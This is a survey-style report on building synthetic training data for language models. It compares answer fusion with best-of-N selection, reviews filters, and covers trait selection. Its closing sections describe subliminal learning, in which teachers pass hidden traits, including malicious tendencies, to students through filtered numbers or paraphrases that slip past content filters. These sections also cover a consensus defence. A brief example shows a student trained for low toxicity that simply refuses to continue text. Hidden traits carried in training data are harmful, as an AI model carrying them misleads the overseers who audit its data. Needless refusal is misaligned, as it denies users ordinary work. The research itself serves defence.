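| GeoFactX, reasoning score (%) | 48.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| MGSM, correct answers (%) | 85.2 | 90.5 | 89.2 |

Training on best-of-N answers raised the win rate on open-ended prompts by 21.0 points, and fusion added another 2.5, about a tenth of the total gain. Fusion accounted for a larger share of the gain in translation (0.8 of 1.8 points), but the total gain there was small.

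Even the 2.5-point difference is uncertain. When Khairi and colleagues compared the two students' answers directly, the best-of-N student was ahead in nine of the 11 languages, winning an average of 50.9% of comparisons across all 11 to the fusion student's 48.6%. In English, the fusion student had done 5.3 points better against Gemini, but it lost the direct comparison by 48.5% to 51.0%. The two students are probably about equally good at open-ended writing, and which one appears better depends on the model they are compared with.

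The evidence from GeoFactX is stronger because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in each language, with Command A's score for comparison.

| Language | Before training | Best-of-N | Fusion | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.2 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.6 |
| Japanese | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 59.3 |
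| Swahili | 35.3 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| Thai | 22.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 25.6 |

Fusion did better than best-of-N in every language except Hindi. In Swahili, it led by 4.4 points, and the student scored 14 points more than the merging model. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khairi and colleagues note that Command A was not built for Swahili or Thai. A merging model can apparently make good use of answers in a language it handles poorly. In English, training on either dataset left the student worse than before.

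On the GeoFactX training prompts, 58.6% of fused answers were correct, compared with 49.8% for best-of-N, 48.9% for DeepSeek-V3 (the most accurate teacher) and 40.5% for Command A alone. The fused data therefore led the best-of-N data by 8.8 points, but the student trained on it led by only 1.8 points.

### Teachers, merging models and the number of candidates

To test other combinations of models, Khairi and colleagues compared the training answers themselves with answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 prompts. Single answers from Command A won 57.9% of the comparisons, averaged over ten languages.

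| Candidates | Best-of-N | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| All five teachers | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B in place of Gemma 3 27B | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Four teachers, without Kimi K2 | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| Five answers from DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |

Replacing one teacher with a much weaker one made little difference, but without Kimi K2, fusion scored 2.5 points lower. When all five answers came from DeepSeek-V3, fusion had no advantage over selection, which suggests that the benefit depends on differences between teachers. But DeepSeek-V3 was not the best teacher for these prompts by reward model score, so five answers from Command A would have been a fairer test.

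In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in English. They had the same model merge either six answers from six different models or six answers from the strongest of the six. Answers merged from different models won 59.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, while answers merged from the strongest model alone won 65.7%. The six models' own scores ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%, so the mix included many poor answers. The two studies are compatible if using several teachers helps only when they are close in quality.

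The choice of merging model seems to matter less than the choice of teachers, as long as the model is large enough. When DeepSeek-V3 merged all five teachers' answers, the win rate was 63.9%, still above best-of-N. Khairi and colleagues tested size separately, by merging answers at the time of use with no training afterwards. Small Gemma 3 models gave better results when they rated the candidates than when they merged them. Merging was better at larger sizes, and the win rate rose by 5.5 points between Gemma 3 27B and Command A. Those two models come from different families, so size may not explain the whole increase. Developers who have only a small model would do better to use it for selection.

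Adding more candidates soon stops helping. In another test without training, fusion gained about 6 points with two candidates, while best-of-N needed about twice as many for a similar gain. Both methods levelled off after seven candidates. In *Thomson*, a report on a model for legal and other professional work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) settled on three candidates and one merging step. Doubling this budget left scores flat or lowered them in four of the five groups of tests.

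Each extra candidate also lengthens the merging model's input. Five candidates of the average answer length in Mora and colleagues' data total about 12,000 characters per prompt.

### How often the limit on selection matters

How much either method gets out of its candidates can be expressed as

s = (Q − M) / (O − M)

where Q is the average quality of the final answers, M is the average quality of all candidates, and O is the average quality of the best candidate for each prompt. Choosing at random gives s = 0 and choosing perfectly gives s = 1. If the candidates average 50 points and the best ones average 70, a method that reaches 58 has s = 0.4. Only fusion can exceed 1.

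Merging several answers sometimes gives a better result than choosing the best one. Khairi and colleagues had Command A translate each text five times and used reference translations to find the best attempt. Merging the five attempts gave a higher average score than always taking the best one in German, Russian and Chinese, but not in the other seven languages. The fused GeoFactX answers also scored higher than the selected ones on the reward model used for selection (7.86 against 7.11). Each selected answer had the highest reward score of its five candidates, so fusion must have exceeded the best candidate on this measure.

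*Don't Rank, Combine!* (2024) describes an earlier translation method that merges parts of candidate translations, using quality estimation as a guide. In English-to-German translation, the method matched the result of always choosing the best single candidate, with 5, 10 and 25 candidates.

Usually, though, selection falls short because the scoring function fails to find the best candidate. In open-ended professional tasks, Chen and colleagues found that a reward model recovered only 15% of the available improvement (s = 0.15), because its scores correlated weakly with true quality. Fusion recovered about 40%, still well short of the best candidate, so a better scoring function could in principle have beaten it.

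Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that selecting one answer should be the default. In their view, merging averages good and bad candidates, which wastes an outstanding answer. On 42 tasks, answers that LLM judges selected from a varied team of models had a win rate of 81.0% against a single strong model, compared with 17.9% for merged answers. The selecting judges' preferences inflated some of these results. With independent judges, win rates shrank by 53–67%, but the order of the methods stayed broadly the same.

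Khairi and colleagues' fused answers did better than both the selected answers and a single answer from Command A, which shows that fusion need not produce an average. The instruction to discard weak parts may be one reason for the difference. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Maryanskyy and colleagues trained students on the merged answers, so their findings apply to training data only indirectly.

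### Why mathematics favours selection

The larger fusion student clearly did worse than the best-of-N student on only one test, MGSM. Without any training, merging five solutions also did slightly worse than best-of-N, giving 91.5% correct answers across seven languages compared with 92.3%. Perfect selection would have given 93.8%, so best-of-N left little room for improvement.

Fusion is also poorly suited to mathematics because the steps of a solution depend on each other. Suppose a baker has 60 rolls, sells half in the morning and then sells a third of the rest. One teacher correctly subtracts 30 and then 10, which leaves 20. Another subtracts 30 and then 20, mistakenly taking a third of the original 60, which leaves 10. A compromise of 15 would match neither solution, and joining the correct first step to the wrong second step would still give 10.

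A shopping list can improve when it gains an item from another list, so its quality is roughly the sum of the quality of its parts. A calculation is more like a product. If cᵢ is 1 when step i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the whole solution is correct only if

c₁ · c₂ · … · c_m = 1

and one bad step makes the result zero. The merging model can't average its way to a correct answer. It has to work out which solution is right, which is what a selector does, and then copy it without introducing an error. Reward models are often well trained for this task because mathematical answers are easy to check.

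Li and colleagues tested merging on MATH, a set of competition problems. A small mathematics model scored 69.6% with a single answer. When a general model of similar size merged several of the mathematics model's answers, the score fell to 68.4%. When the mathematics model merged its own answers, the score was 69.8%, a negligible gain. Khairi and colleagues suggest that a specially trained merging model might do better. They also warn that their student and Command A may have seen some of the mathematics prompts in earlier training, which makes the student results harder to interpret.

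Programs also have to work as a whole, but running them reveals the mistakes. *MLE-World* (2026) had a model write programs for machine-learning competitions and revise them over eight hours. Merging four candidate programs reached an average percentile of 47.2, compared with 39.5 for best-of-N, partly because more of the final programs were valid (96.1% against 88.2%).

### Mixed results with smaller students

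Khairi and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a student of 7 billion parameters. Compared with best-of-N, fusion improved the student's translation by 0.5 xCOMET points but slightly lowered its win rate on open-ended prompts (17.1% against 17.8%). In the direct comparison, the best-of-N student won in every language, by an average of 53.9% to 44.4%. Khairi and colleagues suggest the smaller model needed different training settings, especially since the dataset was small.

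Small students sometimes benefit from merged answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*, used them to train Llama 3.1 8B in English. Four models wrote candidate answers and a fifth merged them. The other datasets in the table used answers from the same five models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against versions of GPT-4, with the AlpacaEval 2 rate adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

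| Training answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.3 | 8.01 | 19.5 |
| One teacher at random per prompt | 25.3 | 8.19 | 26.4 |
| All five teachers' answers | 27.2 | 8.17 | 26.7 |
| Best of five | 35.6 | 8.36 | 38.6 |
| Merged | 43.8 | 8.33 | 40.8 |

The merged data was clearly better than the selected data on AlpacaEval 2, slightly better on Arena-Hard and about equal on MT-Bench. The 8B student was nearly as small as Khairi and colleagues' 7B model, so size alone can't explain the earlier failure. But it had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the 7B base model. Wang and colleagues also used about 66,000 prompts and trained for six passes. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment tests them separately.

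A model can learn from merged answers even when it is the best of the teachers. Gemma 2 9B merged its own answers with those of two weaker models, and training on the results raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.5 to 54.2.

### The merging model's style

Different teachers write in different styles, but fusion passes all their answers through one model. If that model rewrote everything in its own style, the training data would have only that style.

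Khairi and colleagues measured how much of the fused text came from each teacher by matching strings of characters in 50 answers each in Arabic, English and Chinese. The merging model had copied all but a small share of the text from the candidates. Command A's own answers supplied 43–48% of the fused text, whereas best-of-N chose Command A's answer for 52–77% of the prompts. By this measure, fusion drew on the other teachers more than selection did.

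Command A might have been biased towards its own answers, so Khairi and colleagues repeated the check without them. Fusion and best-of-N then both relied most on DeepSeek-V3, which had previously come second. The researchers conclude that the merging model has no such bias. They did find a slight preference for candidates that appeared early in the prompt, which is a reason to shuffle them.

Matching strings is a weak test of style because common words and short phrases can match by chance, and a model can copy every sentence while using its own order, headings and length. The merged answers can also drift towards the candidates' format, as Chen and colleagues found when they let the merging model see the candidates' reasoning. They added an instruction to follow only the format the task required.

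Neither Khairi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how much the fused answers vary from one another, and no one appears to have directly measured how much stylistic variety fusion removes. An experiment could measure this by comparing fused, selected and randomly mixed answers to the same prompts, then repeating the fusion with a different merging model.

The closest evidence comes from teams of models solving open problems. In one case from *The Interaction Tax* (2026), three models worked independently on a mathematical optimisation problem and proposed different kinds of solution. The merging model adopted one of them, a constant function, and the variety was lost. This case concerns the variety of ideas within a single task, so it doesn't show how similar thousands of merged answers to different prompts would sound.

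A uniform style could even help a student that struggles to imitate several teachers at once, if the style suits it. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on programming solutions from a larger model, and its scores on two tests fell by 3.25% and 10.02%. They then had the teacher and the student take turns writing each solution, with the student supplying the stylistic words. Training on these solutions raised the scores by 11.25% and 6.68%. If style has a similar effect in fused data, developers should choose a merging model that writes like the student, because the merging model's style could appear in every training example.

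## Filtering out bad examples

Selection and fusion always produce an answer, even when every candidate is poor, but a *filter* can reject the whole example. Developers can also repair a faulty example, but removing it is simpler, and a teacher can easily write a replacement.

### What filters test

Some filters check only the form of the text, others check whether the answer is correct, and others use a model to rate the text's quality. Form checks take almost no compute, so developers usually run them first.

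A *language identifier* is a small classifier that assigns a probability to each language it was trained on. The filter keeps a text if the target language has the highest probability, or a probability above a threshold. This removes an English answer to a German request, but not a false answer in good German. The identifier is also unreliable on short texts, mixed languages and dialects that were rare in its training data.

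A *length-ratio* filter divides the length of a translation by the length of its source and removes pairs whose ratio falls outside a set range, such as 0.5 to 2. It can catch cases where the translator answered the prompt instead of translating it. The range has to vary by language, since Chinese needs far fewer characters than English. The filter doesn't catch mistranslations of normal length.

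A parser can check the format of structured data. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's framework for generating synthetic data. In one pipeline, a model writes a schema (a list of the fields a record must contain) and several candidate answers, and a program keeps an answer that fits the schema. Training a Nemotron model on this data raised its accuracy on a structured-output test from 80.2% to 86.9%. The paper reports no results for a model trained on unchecked answers, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed. The parser also checks only the format, so it would accept a well-formed record with the wrong date.

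Some filtering rules suit only one dataset. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained models to work through a computer's command line. They removed answers that leaked the teacher's identity. They also removed answers that contained Chinese characters, a rule that would discard every answer in a Chinese-language dataset.

Duplicate filters compare examples by their exact text, by overlapping words (as in Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L limit of 0.7) or by the distance between their embeddings. Word-overlap filters miss paraphrases and can wrongly remove requests that share a long template and differ only in a short question at the end.

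A related filter removes training prompts that overlap with the test set, since a student trained on the test questions gets an inflated score. Pi and colleagues removed every prompt that shared a run of 14 consecutive words or tokens with a test question. This rule can't catch test questions shorter than 14 words or tokens, or match a German prompt to the English test question it translates, so developers of multilingual models should run the check on the English prompts before translating them.

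Tests of correctness need something to compare the answer with. *Unit tests* run a program on inputs with known outputs, so they miss mistakes that those inputs don't trigger. A SQL validator checks less, because a database query can be valid and still answer the wrong question. For this reason, Greco and colleagues combined validators with five LLM judges, and kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidate examples.

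For problems with a short final answer but no known solution, developers can use *self-consistency* filtering. The model attempts each problem K times, and the filter keeps the problem if the most common answer appears often enough, such as in half of the attempts. For example, if 10 of 16 attempts give 42, the filter keeps the problem with 42 as its answer. This method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently, and it removes hard problems that the model solves only occasionally.

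Requests for letters, poems and advice have no single correct answer, so developers score the responses with a reward model or an LLM judge. They score translations with a quality estimation model. In both cases, they remove everything that scores below a threshold. The scoring models can favour long answers, miss falsehoods that are stated confidently, or work poorly in the language of the text.

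Developers can check a judge by having a second one rescore what the first accepted. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had GPT-4o mini rate how well paraphrases kept the original meaning, from 0 to 1, and discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. GPT-5 mini then rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of neutral sentences. The true error rate could be higher, because two judges from the same company may miss the same faults.

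### How many errors remain

Suppose 20% of 1,000 examples are bad, and a filter catches 80% of the bad ones but also discards 10% of the good ones.

| | Good examples | Bad examples | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Removed | 80 | 160 | 67% |
| Kept | 720 | 40 | 5.3% |

In general, if b is the share of bad examples, c the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of good examples that it wrongly discards, the share of bad examples afterwards is

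b′ = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here, bad examples make up 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72) ≈ 0.053 of the data that passes the filter. The filter reduces their share by about three quarters but also discards a tenth of the good data.

On cleaner data, good examples make up more of what the same filter removes. If only 5% of the examples were bad, it would remove 40 bad examples and 95 good ones, so 70% of what it removed would be good. A second filter with the same error rates would cut the share of bad examples left in the earlier case from 5.3% to 1.2%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, which is unlikely if both filters are LLM judges.

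An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that the 800 good examples consist of 720 in standard Arabic and 80 in Moroccan Arabic, and that the filter is a language identifier that recognizes the dialect poorly. It wrongly discards 5% of the good standard examples (36) and 55% of the good dialect ones (44). The overall error rate is still 10% (80 of 800), but the dialect's share of the good examples falls from 10% to 5% (36 of the remaining 720).

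The loss grows if the filter runs at several stages, because the same dialect loses examples each time. Developers can detect it by reporting rejection rates for each language and dialect, then set separate thresholds or generate more candidates for the groups that lose most. Greco and colleagues recommend checking the mix again after filtering, and correcting it by choosing different source material. Where possible, they build a requirement into the generation step, for example by drawing two numbers so that one is always larger, so that no examples have to be discarded for failing it.

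### Consistent answers and worst-rated answers

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for tasks with and without checkable answers. Its method extends Self-Instruct by having the model reason about the sample tasks and plan before it writes a new one.

For mathematics and science, the model writes a question and its answer together. A filter called *answer consistency* then has a model solve the finished question several times and keeps the example only if the most common answer matches the original. Unlike self-consistency, which compares only attempts at the finished question, answer consistency also uses an answer that the model reached while constructing the question, when it had more information. A mismatch means that either the original answer is wrong or the question is too hard for the model, and the filter doesn't distinguish between these cases.

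The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student on three mathematics tests and one science test. The "Worst-rated answer" filter uses a reward model.

| Questions and filter | Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, no filter | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| Self-Instruct, self-consistency | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| Self-Instruct, worst-rated answer | 2,254 | 54.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, no filter | 5,000 | 53.0 |
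| CoT-Self-Instruct, self-consistency | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, worst-rated answer | 2,419 | 56.2 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, answer consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, answer consistency | 10,000 | 58.7 |

Every filter improved the student even though it left less data. Filtering for answer consistency raised accuracy by 10.1 points on one set of competition problems but by only 1.1 to 4.2 points on the other three tests.

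These students were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the final answer matches the target. A wrong target penalizes correct solutions, so mistakes in the data may do more harm than they would in SFT.

Open-ended requests have no target answer, so Yu and colleagues adapted an earlier method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences. The model writes K answers to a prompt x, a reward model rates them, and the prompt's score is the lowest rating:

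s(x) = min_k RM(x, y_k)

This filter judges a prompt by the lowest rating among its answers, because one very bad answer can be a sign that the request is ambiguous or impossible. A prompt whose answers are rated 7, 8 and 7 scores 7, while one whose answers are rated 9, 9 and 2 scores 2. Best-of-N would rank the second prompt's answers higher because it uses only the highest rating.

The earlier method removed every prompt that scored below a single threshold. Yu and colleagues noticed that this changed the mix of topics, because typical scores differ by topic. If answers about programming tend to score lower than answers about business letters, a single threshold removes more programming prompts, including good ones. Yu and colleagues instead generated 32 prompts from each pair of sample tasks and kept the one with the highest score. Both tasks in a pair came from the same category, so each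 category kept its share. They had to generate 160,000 prompts to get 5,000.

### Keeping only successful attempts

A stricter correctness filter keeps only the attempts that solved the task. Pi and colleagues tested this on *trajectories*, complete records of a model's commands and the computer's replies. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, generated tasks and tests to check the results, and also attempted the tasks. The student, Qwen3 8B, then learned from the trajectories by SFT. Before training, it solved 2.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

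| Trajectories kept | Number | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4 |
| Only those the teacher completed | 104,603 | 6.7 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1 |

Both filters roughly halved the student's score. The difference between the first and last rows is only six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks, but it exceeds the reported uncertainty of a little over 2 points on each score.

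Pi and colleagues offer two explanations. The filters discarded more than half of the data, and failed attempts may teach the student what errors look like and how to recover from them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a random subset of 83,448 trajectories for comparison.

Another of their results suggests that the number of examples isn't all that matters. Some of the tasks came from a list of basic skills and the rest from existing problems. Training on only the 139,841 unfiltered trajectories from the skill-based tasks also gave 12.4%, while training on the 124,366 from existing problems gave only 6.2%. If trajectories from existing problems passed the filters more often, the change in the mix could explain part of the drop in performance.

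The tests may also have been wrong, since the teacher wrote them and had a reference solution only when an existing problem came with one. If so, a success filter would have rejected some correct work. The filter probably also favoured easy tasks.

Pi and colleagues adapted a second dataset from existing mathematics and programming prompts, which they could check only for completeness. Removing incomplete trajectories discarded 13% of the data and lowered the score from 9.7% to 8.1%. On the mathematics prompts alone, the same filter raised the score from 5.4% to 7.2%. Both differences are within the uncertainty.

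These results probably differ from Yu and colleagues' because "bad example" means something different in each case. A mathematics problem with the wrong target has little value, but an attempt that ran out of time after 30 sensible commands is still useful because SFT trains the student on each of those commands.

### Filtered data against random subsets

Filtering changes both the quality and the quantity of the data, so a fair test compares the filtered set with a random subset of equal size. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison by applying several published methods of selecting instruction data to two very large public collections. Nearly all of the methods struggled to do significantly better than random selection, though many had originally succeeded on much smaller collections.

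Yu and colleagues' 2025 results are more favourable to filtering. Their main mathematics results don't include a random subset, but the student scored 54.2% when they cut the answer-consistent data to 893 examples to match the size of a rival dataset, compared with 53.0% on 5,000 unfiltered examples. A random 893 of those 5,000 would be unlikely to do better than the full set.

Their experiments with open-ended requests did keep the training set the same size, at 5,000 examples. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives its average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each scored by two GPT-4 judges.

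| Source of the prompts | Unfiltered | Filtered by worst-rated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The filter helped most with prompts from real users, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisier. This fits the earlier calculation, in which filtering helps less when the data is cleaner. For the best prompts, the gain was only 0.8 points, and it came entirely from AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the filtered version did slightly worse with both judges. Generating 32 times as many prompts may not be worth such a small improvement.

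*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compares ways of choosing the sample tasks from which a teacher generates new data. Simple criteria from active learning, which studies which examples help a learner most, outperformed more elaborate scoring by LLM judges. The comparison covers the choice of sample tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering finished examples.

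The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question, because Pi and colleagues reported large losses without controlling for dataset size. On present evidence, filters are most likely to beat a random subset when they test correctness or when the data contain many errors. There is less reason to expect a quality judge to help when the data are already fairly clean, and comparing it with a random subset is an easy way to check.

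### Filtering towards a chosen trait

Developers can also select examples for a particular trait, such as longer answers or less offensive language. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, call this *active inheritance*. For each prompt x, they collect a set Y of candidate answers and keep

y* = argmax f(x, y), over all y in Y

where f is any measure of the trait, or argmin for a trait they want to reduce. The rule is the same as in best-of-N, with f in place of a general reward. Because f only selects text, it can be a simple word count or a formula that gradient-based training couldn't optimise directly.

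The idea grew out of a finding about unfiltered data. Shimabucoro and colleagues trained students on teachers' answers to the ordinary prompts from Alpaca and found unintended changes, which they call *passive inheritance*. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of six teacher-student pairs. Students didn't always become more like their teacher, and some became less biased after learning from a more biased model.

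To steer these changes, Shimabucoro and colleagues collected answers from five models and trained two of them, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, as students. The "random" column shows students trained on an equal number of randomly chosen answers. Lexical diversity is the same kind of score as in the arbitration study. Toxicity is the score of the most toxic of several continuations of a provocative text, averaged over such texts.

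| Trait | Student | Before training | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | Llama 2 7B | 196 | 344 | 326 |
| Length (tokens) | Mixtral | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity | Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Lexical diversity | Mixtral | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity | Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Toxicity | Mixtral | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Selection clearly reduced toxicity and raised lexical diversity, but it did little to increase length. The study's headline 116% gain in length comes from Mixtral, whose answers grew by 173 tokens with selection and by 155 with random choice. For Llama 2, the randomly chosen answers lengthened the student's text more than the selected ones did.

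Selection raised lexical diversity further, to 72.9 for Llama 2 and 79.4 for Mixtral, when the ten candidates came from Llama 2 alone instead of from five models. About half of Mixtral's gain also appeared with random selection. With 5, 10 or 25 candidates per prompt from the five models, Llama 2's gain in diversity grew with the number of candidates, but its gain in length didn't.

A student can improve on the chosen measure in unwanted ways. In one of the study's examples of reduced toxicity, the trained model refuses to continue the text. Shimabucoro and colleagues also warn that selecting for one trait could change other traits that they didn't monitor.

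### Traits that survive filtering

Active inheritance works only for traits that are measurable in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that student models can also acquire traits that are not visible in their training data.

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. According to Gisler and colleagues, a student trained on these numbers chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematics instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher to behave harmfully, and it passed on this behaviour through numbers even after they removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

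The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that started from different random parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory that explains this: under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher.

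A simplified case shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

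Δ = ηJᵀJd

where η is a positive constant. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Nothing in the argument requires the input to mention owls. If the student had started from other parameters, it would have had a different J, and the overlap could be negative. The argument covers only one small step and allows the overlap to be close to zero, so it can't predict which traits a student will acquire or how strongly.

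### Where the signal is and when it transfers

Later studies traced much of the signal to a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how strongly each token in a sequence favours a biased teacher over a neutral one. The five strongest tokens accounted for an average of 67% of the total when the bias was a preference for owls, and 71% when it was a tendency towards malicious answers. Excluding divergence tokens from training mostly stops the transfer, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits. A developer who doesn't suspect a trait has no obvious way to choose those other teachers.

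In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one fixed vector to its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during training. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. In tests of 16 animals, the student did not acquire a preference for those whose vectors had no effect when added directly to the model.

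This account helps explain why transfer between different models is weak, since each model represents a concept by a different vector. But the experiments usually use a teacher that likes an animal, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that they can't show whether the student learns to like the animal or only thinks of it more often.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of these matrices and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). A Qwen model trained on numbers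 from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training.

Tang and colleagues dispute both the role of LoRA and the need for a shared starting point. They observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia 160M. They then trained thousands of students, with different relationships to their teachers, on number sequences. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group, which very few should do by chance.

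| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, at least in these small base models, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability, so the effect might be weaker in a normal pipeline.

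Part of the signal came from how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. This data still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

### Why content filters are not enough

Instruction data consist mostly of ordinary prose, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether prose can also pass a teacher's traits to a student. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge removed unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed any related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, the student chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on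 an ordinary teacher's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

Using sentences that insulted the animal did little to stop the student from picking up the teacher's preference. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The judge was right that the paraphrases kept the hostile meaning, but the trait was in the choice of words, which the filter didn't test.

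Deciding which examples to keep can also introduce a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses an existing set of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With s for an instruction that describes the trait, each pair receives the score

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

which measures how far the instruction strengthens a model's preference for y⁺. After adjusting for length, the method keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Training on them increased the trait more than training on a random subset did, and the effect reached different student models. The selection was deliberate, but a quality judge with an unnoticed preference could conceivably have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a judge's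 hidden trait can reach a student through its scores alone.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for undesirable traits, neither of which requires reading the data. But test results don't fully show what a teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed them.

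Using a teacher from another family should also weaken the effect, but this conflicts with Miranda and colleagues' advice to match families when nothing better is known. It is also not a complete defence. Tang and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. According to Gisler and colleagues, that prose still contained associations with the preferences, so a better filter might have found them.

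### Hidden traits from several teachers

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixing several teachers' data dilutes any one teacher's hidden trait. It used two datasets that both taught the student to end its answers with a joke, a stand-in for a useful skill. One dataset also contained numbers from a model told to love pandas, and the other contained numbers from a model told to love eagles. Training on the pooled data taught the student to add the joke but preserved more of the hidden preferences than a method based on agreement did.

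That method first trains a separate teacher on each dataset, starting from the same base model. The teachers then write new answers together, one token at a time. If all the teachers raise a token's probability relative to the base model, or all lower it, the method applies the smallest of their changes. If some raise it and others lower it, the method keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

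The method keeps a change only when training on both datasets produced it. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.10, and training raises it to 0.30 in one teacher but leaves it at 0.10 in the other. The method uses 0.10 before rescaling, whereas an average would be 0.20. If training also raises the second teacher's probability, to 0.25, the method uses 0.25.

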